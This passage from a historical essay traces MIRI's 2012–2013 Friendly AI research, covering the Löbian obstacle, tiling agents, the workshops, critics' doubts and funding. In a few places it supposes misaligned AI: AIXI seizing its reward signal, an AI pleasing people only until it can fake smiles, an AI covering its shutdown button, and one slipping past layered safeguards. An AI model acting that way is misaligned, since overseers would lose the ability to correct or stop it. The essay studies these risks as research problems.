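One simple repair is to give the first AI a stronger system. Let T₁ be T with the added axiom that whatever T proves is true. An AI that reasons in T₁ can approve a successor that reasons in T. It still can't approve one that reasons in T₁, because Löb's theorem applies to T₁ as well. The successor, reasoning in T, has the original problem and can approve only an AI that reasons in a still weaker system.

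Adding more levels postpones the difficulty. If T₂ adds the axiom that whatever T₁ proves is true, and so on up to T₁₀₀, an AI that starts at T₁₀₀ can have a chain of a hundred successors, reasoning in T₉₉, T₉₈ and so on down to T, each able to prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and colleagues had imagined a million changes in sequence, which would use up a million levels. Even a system that combined all the numbered levels would not help for long. It could prove that any one of them proves only true statements, but it could not prove this about itself. Its first successor would therefore have to use some particular level, and each later successor would have to use a lower one. The institute called this problem the Löbian obstacle.

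In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced a paper on the problem, Yudkowsky (2013) acknowledged that the formal setting, in which an AI proves theorems before every action, was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He wanted proofs because their errors do not accumulate as independent errors do. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the axioms are false, that risk is still 1 per cent after a million valid proofs, because every proof uses the same axioms.

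Readers suggested other ways to keep the total risk down. One pointed out that the risk could fall at each step, from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent to 0.01 per cent and so on, for a total of just over 1 per cent. Someone asked why it would fall so fast. The reply compared it with the steadier growth of China's economy but gave no mechanism.

A graduate student in machine learning proposed using an idea from probability theory, the martingale, which is a process whose expected next value equals its current one. Another reader worked out a version in which an AI has a safety score between 0 and 1, where 0 means permanent disaster, and makes only changes that do not lower the expected score. An AI starting at 0.99 would have at least a 99 per cent chance of never reaching 0, even without a proof at every step. The reader observed that this mostly restated the problem, because nobody knew what the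 score should measure or how to stop its expected value from falling. The student replied that restating a problem can suggest new approaches, which was also Yudkowsky's defence of the paper.

### The workshops

The institute worked on the Löbian obstacle at a one-week workshop in Berkeley in November 2012. The four participants were Yudkowsky, Christiano, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, who like Herreshoff then worked at Google. Christiano arrived with an idea for using probabilities in place of proofs. Yudkowsky (2013) reports in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that they spent the week proving that one version of the idea after another could not work, and that a day after the workshop was supposed to end, they found one that might.

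This success persuaded the institute to hold five more workshops in 2013. It wanted to make progress on the problems, introduce them to more researchers and find people to hire. MIRI's *Research Workshops*, a list of the events, and Muehlhauser's review of the year, MIRI's *2013 in Review*, give these details:

| Workshop | Participants and length | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012, Berkeley | 4 for a week | The core of a paper on truth in probabilistic logic |
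| April 2013, Berkeley | 12 over three weeks, 5 of them throughout | An improved version of the November result, a paper on cooperation between programs, and progress on the Löbian obstacle |
| July 2013, Berkeley | 8 for a week | A proof that one way of learning mathematical generalisations goes wrong |
| September 2013, Berkeley | 11 for a week | Partial progress on formalising a decision theory, and some new practice problems |
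| November 2013, Oxford | 11 for a week | Ideas that the December workshop developed |
| December 2013, Berkeley | 13 for a week | Seven short technical reports |

The April workshop was an experiment in which the institute gathered as many people as it could and let them try as many problems as they could, to learn which problems were tractable and which people were good at them. The institute had planned to send eight of the twelve participants home after nine days and keep the original four for the rest of the workshop (MIRI, 2013). The later workshops were smaller in scope, and July's produced less progress per day than April's.

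Patrick LaVictoire and others wrote up the April result on cooperation, which put Löb's theorem to good use. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose each player is a program that can read the other's code and cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other will. Two such programs do cooperate, although it might seem that each would wait forever for the other. If there is a proof that both cooperate, each will find it and cooperate. The programs' own rules therefore establish that if "both cooperate" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, "both cooperate" is therefore provable, so each program finds a proof and cooperates. MIRI considered this idea, which the writer Douglas Hofstadter had proposed informally as "superrationality", to be mostly converted from philosophy into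 mathematics.

July's main result was negative. Abram Demski had been looking for a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, so that a reasoner who had checked many numbers could become more confident that every number had some property. The group proved that a method which becomes certain of all true statements of this kind can end up assigning zero probability to some true statements of a more complicated kind, which say that for every number there is another number with a certain relation to it.

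All this took very little labour. The five workshops of 2013 took at most about a year and a half of one person's work. The total was between 58 and 79 person-weeks, depending on how long the part-time participants stayed in April. MIRI expected the later workshops to cost about $5,000 each, so the money spent on one month of the old Visiting Fellows programme would have covered three. Of the 35 researchers who attended, fifteen had doctorates and three held faculty posts as assistant professors or above. Muehlhauser described them as very bright, but nearly all were under 30 with few publications, and he wanted to attract people with more experience.

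The institute was unsure whether to hire anyone, both because it was short of money for salaries and because it thought it should first find out cheaply, by trying different kinds of workshops, how best to produce this sort of research. At the end of 2013 it had five full-time staff, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher. The following March, MIRI's *Research Updates* (2014) reported four new researchers, two of them for Friendly AI. With Yudkowsky, the staff then had three Friendly AI researchers, one more than the institute had confirmed for its team in 2004.

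### What the two main papers solved

The November 2012 workshop had started from Alfred Tarski's proof in the 1930s that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic can't define which of its own sentences are true. If it could, someone could write a sentence meaning "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly if it were not true. An AI judging whether its successor's beliefs will be true runs into a similar difficulty when both use the same language.

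Christiano proposed letting the system assign probabilities to its own sentences and know those probabilities almost exactly. Yudkowsky's example was the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If the system assigns it 29 per cent, the sentence is true and should have been given a probability of 1, but if the system assigns it 30 per cent, the sentence is false and should have been given a probability of 0.

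The team removed the contradiction by making the system very slightly uncertain about its own probabilities. It assigns the sentence 30 per cent, but it does not know whether its figure is a tiny bit below 30 per cent or not. It gives a 30 per cent chance to being just below and 70 per cent to the alternative. The sentence is true only if the figure is below 30 per cent, so 30 per cent is the right probability to give it. If somebody asks whether the figure is above 29.99 per cent, the system can answer with certainty. The general rule, called a reflection principle, is:

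If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P("φ") < b) = 1.

P(φ) is the probability the system assigns to φ, and the quotation marks indicate that the system is reasoning about its own assignment. The rule gives the system arbitrarily precise, but not exact, information about its own probabilities.

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The proof showed that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists, but it did not show how to compute one or solve the successor problem. Yudkowsky wrote that the team still needed a computable version and a step-by-step account of how a self-modifying agent would use it.

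One reader of the draft soon found another problem with using these probabilities to make decisions. Suppose option B pays 5, and option A pays 10 unless a certain sentence G is true, in which case it pays nothing. G means "the probability of G is less than 10 per cent", so the system gives it a probability of 10 per cent, and A should be worth about 9. But if the agent is almost certain that it won't choose A, the theory barely limits the probability of G given that it chooses A. The agent may put that probability above one half, which makes A look worth less than 5. It then chooses B, confirming its belief that it wouldn't choose A. Another reader had run into similar cases and thought that applying the theory to decisions would require further insights.

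The second paper, by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, addressed the successor problem directly. They called an agent "tiling" if it would approve building agents very similar to itself, with the same goals, so that the pattern could repeat like tiles on a floor. They described technical ways round the Löbian obstacle. Herreshoff's "infinite waterfall" arranges formal systems in an endless descending series, in which an agent using one system can trust a successor using the next, so no successor is the last. Its weakness is that an agent whose goal is for somebody eventually to press a button may prove that its successor will get the button pressed, and so hand over without pressing it. Each successor can reason the same way, so the button may never be pressed. Benja Fallenstein's approach, "parametric polymorphism", has the agent prove its claims for an unspecified level of trust rather than a particular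 one. This avoids the endless postponement but somewhat limits what the agent can prove.

Yudkowsky presented these methods as partial solutions and thought the paper's greater value lay in two deeper problems that it made possible to state.

The first is that real agents rely on probabilities, which can go down as well as up. A valid proof remains valid whatever else one learns, so an AI can let an untrusted program search for proofs and check the ones it finds. But with evidence, an untrusted program could show the AI five tests that a new design passed and leave out the twenty it failed. The AI must also approve a successor that will learn new things, which may overturn the judgements behind the approval. The abstract left open what rule a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should follow. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketched basic tiling results for agents that maximise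 expected utility only in 2025, in *Understanding Trust*.

The other problem is that real agents have limited time, so they can't search through every possible successor for the best one. If they accept any that is good enough, they may accept a poor one. Requiring only that the successor be better than the present agent is too vague until somebody specifies how to compare them.

### A list that grew

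The tiling paper partly solved one problem and added two harder ones, so the list of open problems grew. Yudkowsky welcomed this because the new problems would have made little sense to readers who had not worked through the first. He said that if somebody listed five important properties the paper's design lacked, he would count that as significant progress.

When solving problems exposes new ones, an estimate of the total effort depends mostly on how many new problems each solution exposes. Suppose a team starts with ten known problems, each problem takes one person-year to solve, and every two solutions expose one new problem on average. The total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, or 20 person-years. It rises to 50 person-years if every ten solutions expose eight new problems, and to 100 if they expose nine. If each solution exposes one or more, the expected total has no limit. Nobody could measure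 this rate after a year of workshops. The rate may also be high at the start of a subject and fall later, in which case the list of known problems can grow while research is progressing well.

Muehlhauser wrote that the programme as Yudkowsky conceived it broke down into "dozens of sub-problems". He thought that finding and formulating these problems was itself a challenge, and that several years of specialising in Friendly AI especially helped with it. The tiling paper had taken about two months of researchers' time. At that rate, writing up 36 problems would take six person-years and still leave most of them unsolved, and the institute had one full-time researcher. To save Yudkowsky time, it tried having him sketch a problem in a Facebook group for Robby Bensinger and others to turn into clear articles.

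The institute's 2013 strategy statement, its essay on philosophy and mathematics, and its review of the year do not estimate the total effort needed for Friendly AI. They give the cost of a workshop and the number of people who came, but not the number of researchers needed, or a budget or date for a complete theory. The essay quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase "philosophy with a deadline" but does not give a date for the deadline.

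The institute's goal had also become less definite. In 2000 its tax form gave its purpose as creating a Friendly AI. From 2013, according to Timelines, the form listed research, raising awareness and giving advice, followed by building such an AI "as necessary". Muehlhauser doubted that the most likely route to a good outcome was for the institute to build most of a Friendly AI itself. He wanted as much research as possible to be available when AGI was close, a goal with no point at which the research would be enough.

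### Whether anyone could judge the programme

Yudkowsky thought all this was normal for the beginning of a subject. He compared it to chess. A program with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by following every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game. No real computer can do this, and describing the method is a long way from building Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov. But somebody who couldn't describe even the unlimited version would be too confused about chess to build a limited one. He admitted that nobody could be certain the same held for self-modifying AI, and added that "every line of investigation has to start somewhere".

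He could also point to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that uses Solomonoff induction and needs infinite computing power. He thought AIXI was wrong in several ways, but more useful than a vaguer theory because it was exact enough for him to say precisely what was wrong with it, including that it might seize control of its reward signal.

A reader called Jonah raised the most serious doubt about the tiling paper. He argued that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI, so work on any one of them was very unlikely to matter. He expected the first AGI to have many interacting specialised parts, as a human mind does, rather than a mathematically defined goal. Early bridge-builders also faced a vast number of possible designs, but when they tested a material and found it too weak, they could rule out every design that used it. Jonah thought safety research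 would become much more feasible once people could see what AGI would look like.

Yudkowsky answered that research is not like guessing a password, where every wrong guess is worthless, because different programs share ideas. By Jonah's argument, he said, sixty years of AI research should have achieved nothing. Ideas do carry over from one design to another, so this reply refutes the figure of ten billion, but it doesn't show that these particular ideas would carry over to the AI that people eventually built. There was some doubt about that even within the institute's circle. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a participant who favoured the technical research said that the fastest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", very different from a system designed for safety from the start.

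The graduate student in machine learning took a position between theirs. The student doubted that an AI would need to prove its changes safe, and expected researchers to solve most of the institute's problems as a side effect of more fundamental work on AI. But the student was not very confident of this and thought people with different intuitions could reasonably pursue different programmes.

Outsiders could check the mathematics. Within days of the draft on probabilistic logic, a reader noticed that its main theorem was trivial as stated, and the team found that a single mark was missing. It is much harder to check whether a theorem brings anyone closer to a Friendly AI. Both a method that works and one that fails in an instructive way can be progress, but a donor who accepts this has no result that would count against the programme. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, a sympathetic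 guide for donors, later made a related complaint that the institute's abstract work required considerable belief in its long-term vision and was "hard to independently judge".

Muehlhauser felt that the institute had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in the previous twelve years combined. He also wrote that, counting unpublished work, Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress in those twelve years than the institute and its workshops made in 2013, but nobody outside the institute could check this.

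A fairer test might be whether researchers with no tie to the institute took up its problems. Muehlhauser believed they could, because he had found related earlier work in fields such as economics, logic and computer science for every problem Yudkowsky had described. The workshops led to less independent work than he had hoped. The top researchers he approached complained most often that the institute's work was not formal enough, or was so unclear that following it would take more effort than they were willing to make.

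## Whether a small group could finish the theory before others built AI

The institute's research had no stated end, but a theory of Friendliness would come too late if somebody else built a dangerous AI first. That could happen even if the institute's mathematics was good. The problem could also prove too hard for a small group outside the universities, however much time it had. Extra care makes a theory more likely to be right but also more likely to be late.

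### Engelbart's team

In November 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist who shared a blog with Yudkowsky, described an imaginary company called UberTool. It would make a set of tools, use them to make better tools, and repeat this so fast that it could more or less take over the world. Hanson asked what would make such a plan believable, then offered a real case to test it on. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) republished the exchange that followed.

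Douglas Engelbart's team was a real case of a small group working from an early insight. In a 1962 paper, Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at solving problems, including the problem of making better computer tools. He foresaw in some detail what those tools would look like, and he led a skilled team that built many of them. In 1968 the team showed the computer world a mouse, linked text and video conferencing. Engelbart's insight seemed a good candidate for carrying a small team far ahead of everyone else. But the team lost most of its funding in the 1970s and broke up, and other people turned its ideas into products. In "Friendly Teams", one of the posts listed in *A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson*, Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

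Hanson had made a similar argument to Yudkowsky ten years earlier, on the Extropians mailing list. He reasoned that if half a dozen big insights explained most progress in AI, somebody could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anybody else. No such page existed, so he concluded that progress must depend on many small insights that take years to learn. This is good evidence about the insights people already had in 1998, but weaker evidence about the ones they were missing, which might have been larger.

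In 1998, Yudkowsky addressed this question using a finding from biology that the sizes of the mutations behind an adaptation follow an exponential distribution, with a few large ones and many small ones. If insights follow the same pattern, the largest fifth supply about half of the progress. A small team that found all of these would be well ahead of its rivals but would still have about half of the work left.

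He replied that Engelbart's tools were "insufficiently recursive". They sped up some of the team's work but left the brains doing the thinking unchanged, whereas a seed AI could rewrite the part of itself that thinks. If a team spends a tenth of its time on typing and filing, and its tools cut that to nothing, it works about 11 per cent faster, but the tools can't speed it up any further.

That seems right about why Engelbart's team did not take off, and it makes the team a poor model of a working seed AI. But until the institute had a seed AI, it was, like Engelbart's team, a small group of people with ordinary brains and tools, so Hanson's argument applied to all the research that had to come first. Yudkowsky did not think the matter obvious. He described wearing himself out on a walk by asking why he believed what he did about how much of AI "compresses to large insights" and how much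 was unavoidable detail.

### Outsiders in mathematics

The doubts became more personal in 2010. In *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, multifoliaterose, a LessWrong user with a background in pure mathematics, worried that Yudkowsky was far too confident of his own importance to the world. As a reason for doubt, the critic wrote around the same time that they knew of only two people without a doctorate in mathematics or a related field who had produced anything memorable in pure mathematics in about 70 years: Kurt Heegner and Martin Demaine. The critic added that self-taught mathematicians tend to underestimate how hard original research is, and compared the institute to one founded in the 1800s to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

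Heegner, one of the two exceptions, published a solution to an old problem of Gauss's in 1952, but number theorists accepted it only after his death. Demaine, the other, did much of his work with his son Erik, a professor of computer science. These cases show that an outsider can be right for years before being accepted, or can do well by working with an insider.

The critic put the chance that Yudkowsky would play a critical part in a successful Friendly AI project at less than one in a billion, which annoyed many people. One reader questioned the figure and split it into three factors: the chance that anyone ever creates a Friendly AI, the chance that the institute contributes if so, and the chance that Yudkowsky contributes if the institute does. Each factor would have to be around one in a thousand, which is hard to believe of the last. Another reader counted fewer than a thousand people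 who had publicly said they meant to build a Friendly AI. If there is a 10 per cent chance that one of them succeeds, the average member's chance is at least one in 10,000. The critic replied that the group would grow enormously once AGI came within reach, and that announcing an interest does not give anyone the skills.

I don't think either number deserves much weight, because the choice of comparison group does nearly all the work.

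The critic said the estimate would rise a thousandfold, to one in a million, if Yudkowsky showed that he could attract and work well with collaborators, including leading AI academics.

Yudkowsky replied that nobody can learn which problems in Friendly AI are critical by studying the psychology of the people working on them. If a problem counted as important only when many people were already working on it, nobody could ever be right to start on a neglected one. The gap he pointed to was real, since almost nobody was working on how a self-modifying agent should make decisions. But the critic's history of mathematics was about who was likely to solve the problem, and the record of similar people is relevant evidence for that. One reader said that such a record lowers the probability of success, and that the open question is whether the reduction is enough to outweigh everything else.

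Commenters also disagreed about how many people the job needed. One asked whether a one-in-a-billion chance meant it needed a billion Yudkowskys. Another replied that one person will probably fail to get a couch down the stairs, but two will probably manage it. The critic agreed, and wanted the institute to collaborate with existing institutions rather than work alone. A commenter who was also trying to contribute to Friendly AI accepted the benefits of a larger community but saw two obstacles. The problem was extremely hard to explain to newcomers, and open research might leave behind tools that made it easy to build an AI with arbitrary goals. In 2014 the critic added a note saying that the post's criticisms no longer applied to MIRI.

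### Karnofsky's review

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell had more influence over donors. In May 2012, he explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not recommend the institute. He saw no specific evidence that its staff were suited to the tasks the institute had set itself.

The institute meant to develop both AI and Friendliness theory before anyone else developed AI, and it believed that its people reasoned unusually well. Karnofsky thought such people should have some objectively impressive successes, such as a commercially useful invention that posed no danger, or endorsements from people whose judgement others trusted. The institute had passed up chances to test itself in this way. It seemed to publish little per person, and its core staff seemed to spend more time on blog posts and rationality training than on theory. He also feared that it hired and listened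 to people who already shared its views.

He also mentioned a theft of $118,803 in 2009, about 22 per cent of that year's $541,080 budget. The theft is some evidence about the institute's management, but very little about whether its researchers could prove theorems.

Karnofsky's other doubt applied to any team. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent even if the institute had a formal argument for its AI's safety and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, but admitted he had no tight argument for the figure. If he was right, hiring better mathematicians would not have helped much.

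Luke Muehlhauser read a draft and generally agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but never clearly answered in its writing. He said he was working on both problems. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour and thought the new leadership was an improvement. But Muehlhauser's promise to run the organisation better did not settle whether a well-run institute could solve the problem.

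### Arriving first with an unsafe AI

In 2008, Shane Legg commented on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky's account of why he had stopped planning to build an AI before the theory was ready. Legg expected Friendliness to take longer to solve than the first powerful AGI would take to build, so he thought a team that insisted on finishing the theory first was unlikely to build AGI first.

Vladimir Nesov, another reader, replied that winning has no value unless the winner's AI leads to a good outcome. A team that left out Friendliness to finish sooner would only bring the disaster forward. Yudkowsky added that Friendliness could not be bolted on: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." He compared the problem to a sheer blank wall, whose difficulty does not depend on how much time a team has. He thought people could not see what the problem required until they stopped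 thinking about their rivals.

Legg was not persuaded. The institute was one small group among many, it was attempting a harder version of the problem, and it allowed itself fewer methods. Nesov's reply shows why a careful team should not rush, but that team would still die with everyone else if another team built an unsafe AGI first. Legg preferred to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, whoever built it, even if that meant it would "only probably" kill everyone.

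Nesov agreed that a plan with a known 1 per cent chance of working would be worth using if the alternative were almost certain doom, but he doubted that the builders of a hasty AI would know they had even that chance. A reader called Yvain suggested that the team keep researching Friendliness until the last moment at which it could still beat its competitors.

Whether Yvain's rule works depends on how safety improves with research. Suppose a team could build an AI whenever it liked. Its theory has a 5 per cent chance of being right today, that chance rises by five percentage points a year, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival builds a fatal AI. The team does best to launch after eight or nine years, when its overall chance of a good outcome is about 19 per cent. If it waits until it is 95 per cent sure of its theory, that falls to about 14 per cent. But if the theory is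 worthless until it is complete, launching early has no chance of success, and the team can only keep working and hope to finish before a rival does. Yudkowsky thought the problem was like this, while Legg thought partial safety was worth having.

### The case for imperfect safety

In January 2013, Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala developed the case for partial safety in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*. They described the institute's plan as to develop a perfect theory, then use it to build a safe AGI before anyone else built one. They accepted that the institute led on theory, but saw no reason to think it would lead on building. The AGI projects of the time were big, messy systems, and Fox and Sotala argued that a team willing to use any rule of thumb that worked would have a decisive advantage over one that used only proven methods.

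People at the institute had told Fox and Sotala that its theory would be an advantage, since the decisions needed for Friendliness were also decisions about how to design an AGI. Fox and Sotala doubted this advantage would last beyond the design stage, because a working program would need shortcuts and compromises that the theory did not cover. The program would then no longer be provably Friendly, and it would need the same practical safeguards as other groups' programs.

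They compared a bet on a perfect theory, with a 10 per cent chance of achieving complete safety, to a bet on an imperfect measure, with a 40 per cent chance of achieving something that works 40 per cent of the time. The second bet succeeds more often, 16 per cent of the time. They wanted people to work on both approaches, but suggested that the institute might do best to concentrate on its theory while the builders of messy systems worked on safeguards.

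In the comments, Yudkowsky objected to the second 40 per cent figure. He had seen many safety ideas whose inventors thought they might have a 40 per cent chance of working, and he was sure the real figure was zero. He argued, as the institute had in 2010, that small independent risks add up over a long run of self-modifications. He said anyone who did not deal with this problem was certain to fail, though he did not claim that his own approach was perfectly safe.

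Which bet is better depends on how often the imperfect measure works. At 25 per cent the two are equal, and below that the theory is better. Sotala and Fox offered their 40 per cent only as an illustration and gave no evidence for it, and Yudkowsky's zero rested on his assumption about a long run of changes that nobody could check.

Readers then asked what the institute's backup was if a proof turned out to be wrong. One proposed several layers of security. Three independent layers that each fail 20 per cent of the time would all fail at once less than 1 per cent of the time. Another reader thought a superhuman AI would find a single weakness that got it past every layer, in which case extra layers would add almost nothing. Yudkowsky saw some use for alarms that would prompt the programmers to abandon a design. But he expected most people to fix whatever had set off the alarm and carry on,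 which he thought was suicidal.

### The conversation of October 2013

In October 2013 Karnofsky arranged a meeting with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. He brought Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student in machine learning, and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The three had often complained to one another about the institute's strategy, and Karnofsky admitted that he did not really know what it was. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell, holds the transcript.

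Yudkowsky began by saying that civilisation did not seem to be handling Friendliness and that he did not expect this to change, "so our mission: just go do it." He wanted to gather people who could map all the theoretical problems between the present and a Friendly AI, and to find the money to pay them. He had never had much hope of giving some AGI project, 30 years later, results that would make its AI safe. In his view, the eventual builders need not work for the institute, but they would have to take the danger seriously from the start.

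He expected 10 per cent of the work to go into the "meta-utility function", the rule by which the AI works out what to value. The other 90 per cent would go into building the rest of the AI so rigorously that this rule kept working as the AI improved itself. This split makes Legg's objection harder to answer. If an ordinary AGI takes 900 person-years and the extra rigour doubles that to 1,800, the meta-utility function would add another 200. The careful team would then need 2,000 person-years and its rival 900.

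Muehlhauser called it "quite a reasonable objection" to ask how a nonprofit could build a Friendly AI before the world built AGI. Yudkowsky said he did not really think in those terms; he looked at the problem and tried to direct resources at it.

### Whether safety had to come first in the design

Amodei asked whether a Friendly AI could include a vision system that was trained by statistical learning and that its makers did not fully understand. He thought Google might have a very good one within 10 or 20 years. Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about this, because a vision system supplies beliefs and does not choose actions. He worried more about the parts that set policy, and most about any part that could change the AI's own program. He thought people might reuse pieces of a messy AI in a Friendly one, but he doubted that they could fit a Friendly design onto the whole messy AI afterwards.

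Steinhardt thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later they could add it to a project. Building safety in from the beginning would take the least technical work but much more persuasion, because every serious project would have to agree to start that way.

They also disagreed about testing. Yudkowsky returned to the danger he had raised with Hibbard, of an AI that pleases people only until it can make smiles without them. He supposed that this AI had first made people happy 10,000 times in a row. Steinhardt and Amodei found it strangely brittle and doubted that anything so badly built would become powerful. Yudkowsky answered that the AI understood the difference between smiles and happiness, and that it was the programmers who had misunderstood. An AI can notice its false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but an AI with the wrong goal predicts well and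 achieves that goal.

An ordinary project will fix any fault that stops its AI from working, so if bad goals usually show up as poor performance, commercial developers will do much of the institute's work for it. Steinhardt thought these developers had a strong incentive to find ways of giving an AI goals that nobody could write out by hand. He mentioned programs that worked out a driver's preferences by watching the driver. Yudkowsky replied that people had already sorted the roads into types for those programs. Steinhardt conceded that he knew of nobody working on the general problem, and Yudkowsky said he expected the same to be true in 30 years.

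Amodei thought the central disagreement was about transparency, or how easily people could see what an AI was thinking and planning. Yudkowsky accepted that if Friendly AI turned out much easier than he expected, the reason would probably be that AIs were transparent. He did not expect them to be, because researchers had usually looked for methods that worked before looking for ways to understand them.

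### Whether mathematicians had the right skills

Steinhardt was not sure mathematicians were the best people for the job, and Karnofsky wanted the institute to spend more time with academics who worked on AI. Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky and a "self-crafted team", and needed a large, decentralised field like string theory. Yudkowsky said he would find that approach much more attractive if he could see how everybody might learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody learning to build an AGI five years earlier. Karnofsky replied that people had sometimes agreed to hold back a dangerous technology until they were ready.

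When Karnofsky asked what Yudkowsky could do that academics could not, Yudkowsky said he didn't really know. He did name a habit from computer security, where people who invent a system immediately try to break it. He saw hardly anyone do this with their ideas about Friendly AI. Steinhardt said his own adviser did it all the time. Karnofsky thought people criticised these ideas carelessly because they did not take the subject seriously, and would do better if they did. Amodei objected that all of Yudkowsky's examples came from Friendly AI, a field too small to have 50 good people to compare him with.

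Yudkowsky said Benja Fallenstein, who had been working on the problems for many weeks, might well be acquiring the ability too. This somewhat supports Karnofsky's view that able people could learn the work, although one promising recruit is far short of a field like string theory.

The choice of problems had also favoured mathematicians. The 2013 workshops had spent a lot of effort on the Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky said might not be an obstacle to AI at all. He valued it because it was one of the very few problems precise enough for other people to work on. Steinhardt was much more interested in how an AI could learn somebody's goals.

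At the end of the meeting they tried to state a new problem. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that pursues a goal but has no reason to get rid of its own shutdown button. Steinhardt suggested a program that checks an input at regular intervals and stops whenever it reads a 1. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could obey this rule and still cover the button, because stopping would keep it from its goal. Steinhardt agreed, and thought researchers would have to solve several other problems before tackling that version. Yudkowsky guessed that stating the Löbian obstacle had been about half of the work on it.

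The meeting produced no estimate of how many people or years Friendly AI itself would need. Yudkowsky thought an AI that answered questions and had no goals of its own would take 50 years longer than a Friendly one. Amodei inferred that Yudkowsky considered such things possible but too slow. Yudkowsky agreed, and said there was very little that people could not do in 200 years, the time he usually allowed. He saw the difficulty as how much sooner somebody would build an AGI.

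### Gradual and sudden progress

How much sooner, and with how much warning, depended on the question Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated in 2008. A post at Econlib (2013) sided with Hanson and argued that superintelligence, if it came at all, would come gradually and from many places, not in a sudden "foom" that gave one project a huge lead. In *New report*, Yudkowsky announced a paper that presented much of the question as a set of open problems, which he hoped economists would work on.

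Several of the critics' arguments depend on AI progressing gradually. Karnofsky expected people to build useful AI tools long enough before AGI to use them to solve the problems that the institute was attacking with pure theory. Sotala and Fox's imperfect safeguards are more useful if people can watch them fail, repair them and try again. Yudkowsky accepted the general point in the October meeting, saying he would be much more optimistic that civilisation would cope if he expected a series of AI disasters, each somewhat worse than the last.

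His own case for finishing the theory first depends on progress being sudden or nearly sudden. People could inspect an AI's changes if it made a few important ones a year, but not if it made a billion in a week. Fox and Sotala conceded that if an intelligence explosion was certain to follow soon after the first AGI, the institute should pursue its theory even with poor odds of finishing. But they thought nobody knew whether an explosion would follow that soon.

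The doubts about outsiders, and about proofs that rest on a wrong definition of safety, apply whether progress is fast or gradual, but gradual progress gives people more chances to discover that the definition is wrong.

Hanson's argument counts against both the institute's plan and the need for it. If AI takes thousands of small insights from a large community, a small team will not build a Friendly AI first, but no other small team will suddenly take over the world either. If a few large insights are enough, a small team could succeed, but a careless team could also build AI first. The plan looks worst in a mixed case, where a large field approaches AGI over many years and the last step is sudden. The large field then builds AGI first, as Legg expected, and has little chance to correct its mistakes.

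## Whether new knowledge or money and recruitment changed the estimates

The institute's leaders attributed each change in their estimates to new knowledge: a better design in 2000, a fatal error in their approach in 2002, and, by 2013, problems that nobody could yet state. But a lack of money may also have influenced their views. When the institute could pay one thinker and no programmers, it had a reason to prefer theory, whether or not Friendly AI needed theory.

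If the institute was learning that the problem was harder, its revisions should follow new arguments or results and increase the estimated effort, and new money should not reverse them. If it was fitting its estimates to the money and staff it had, the revisions should follow changes in income or staff, and a large donation should revive plans it had dropped for lack of money.

### Income and staff

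Brandon Reinhart, a LessWrong reader with no connection to the institute, examined its tax filings for 2002 to 2009 before deciding whether to donate. His *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) describes a very small organisation that paid Yudkowsky through research grants until 2005. In 2004 it ran a matching drive for $10,000. It declared a balance of $95,105 at the start of 2006, but Reinhart calculated $165,284 from the 2005 filing. He thought the institute had probably left some of its 2005 expenses out of that filing.

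In February 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area. That December Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, offered to match donations up to $100,000, ten times the size of the 2004 drive. Other donors gave the full amount within two months. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, together most of that year's donations.

The move may have helped bring in the money. One commenter on Reinhart's *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), an earlier draft of the analysis, suspected that Thiel would never have supported an institute in Atlanta, because donors like to meet the people they fund. Another replied that the institute mainly produced philosophical essays, which people could write somewhere cheaper.

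In November 2009 Amy Willey, then an intern, discovered that two former employees had stolen $118,803. Judging from later filings, the Institute had about $170,000 in net assets at the end of that year, so the theft was equivalent to 70 per cent of what was left. If its plans had depended closely on money, they should have shrunk then, yet by the following summer it was offering Visiting Fellows free flights, rooms and meals.

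Donors made up the loss quickly. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the businessman Edwin Evans offered to match up to $125,000 between December 2010 and January 2011, and the institute ran another $125,000 challenge that summer. The institute still depended on a few people. Its staff told Karnofsky in February 2011 that Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 it had raised over the past year. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* includes the Thiel Foundation, Tallinn and Evans among the donors who have each given at least $500,000 since 2000.

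ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a summary of the tax filings, gives the totals from 2010 onwards. The last column lists changes in leadership and research staff.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end | Leaders and researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
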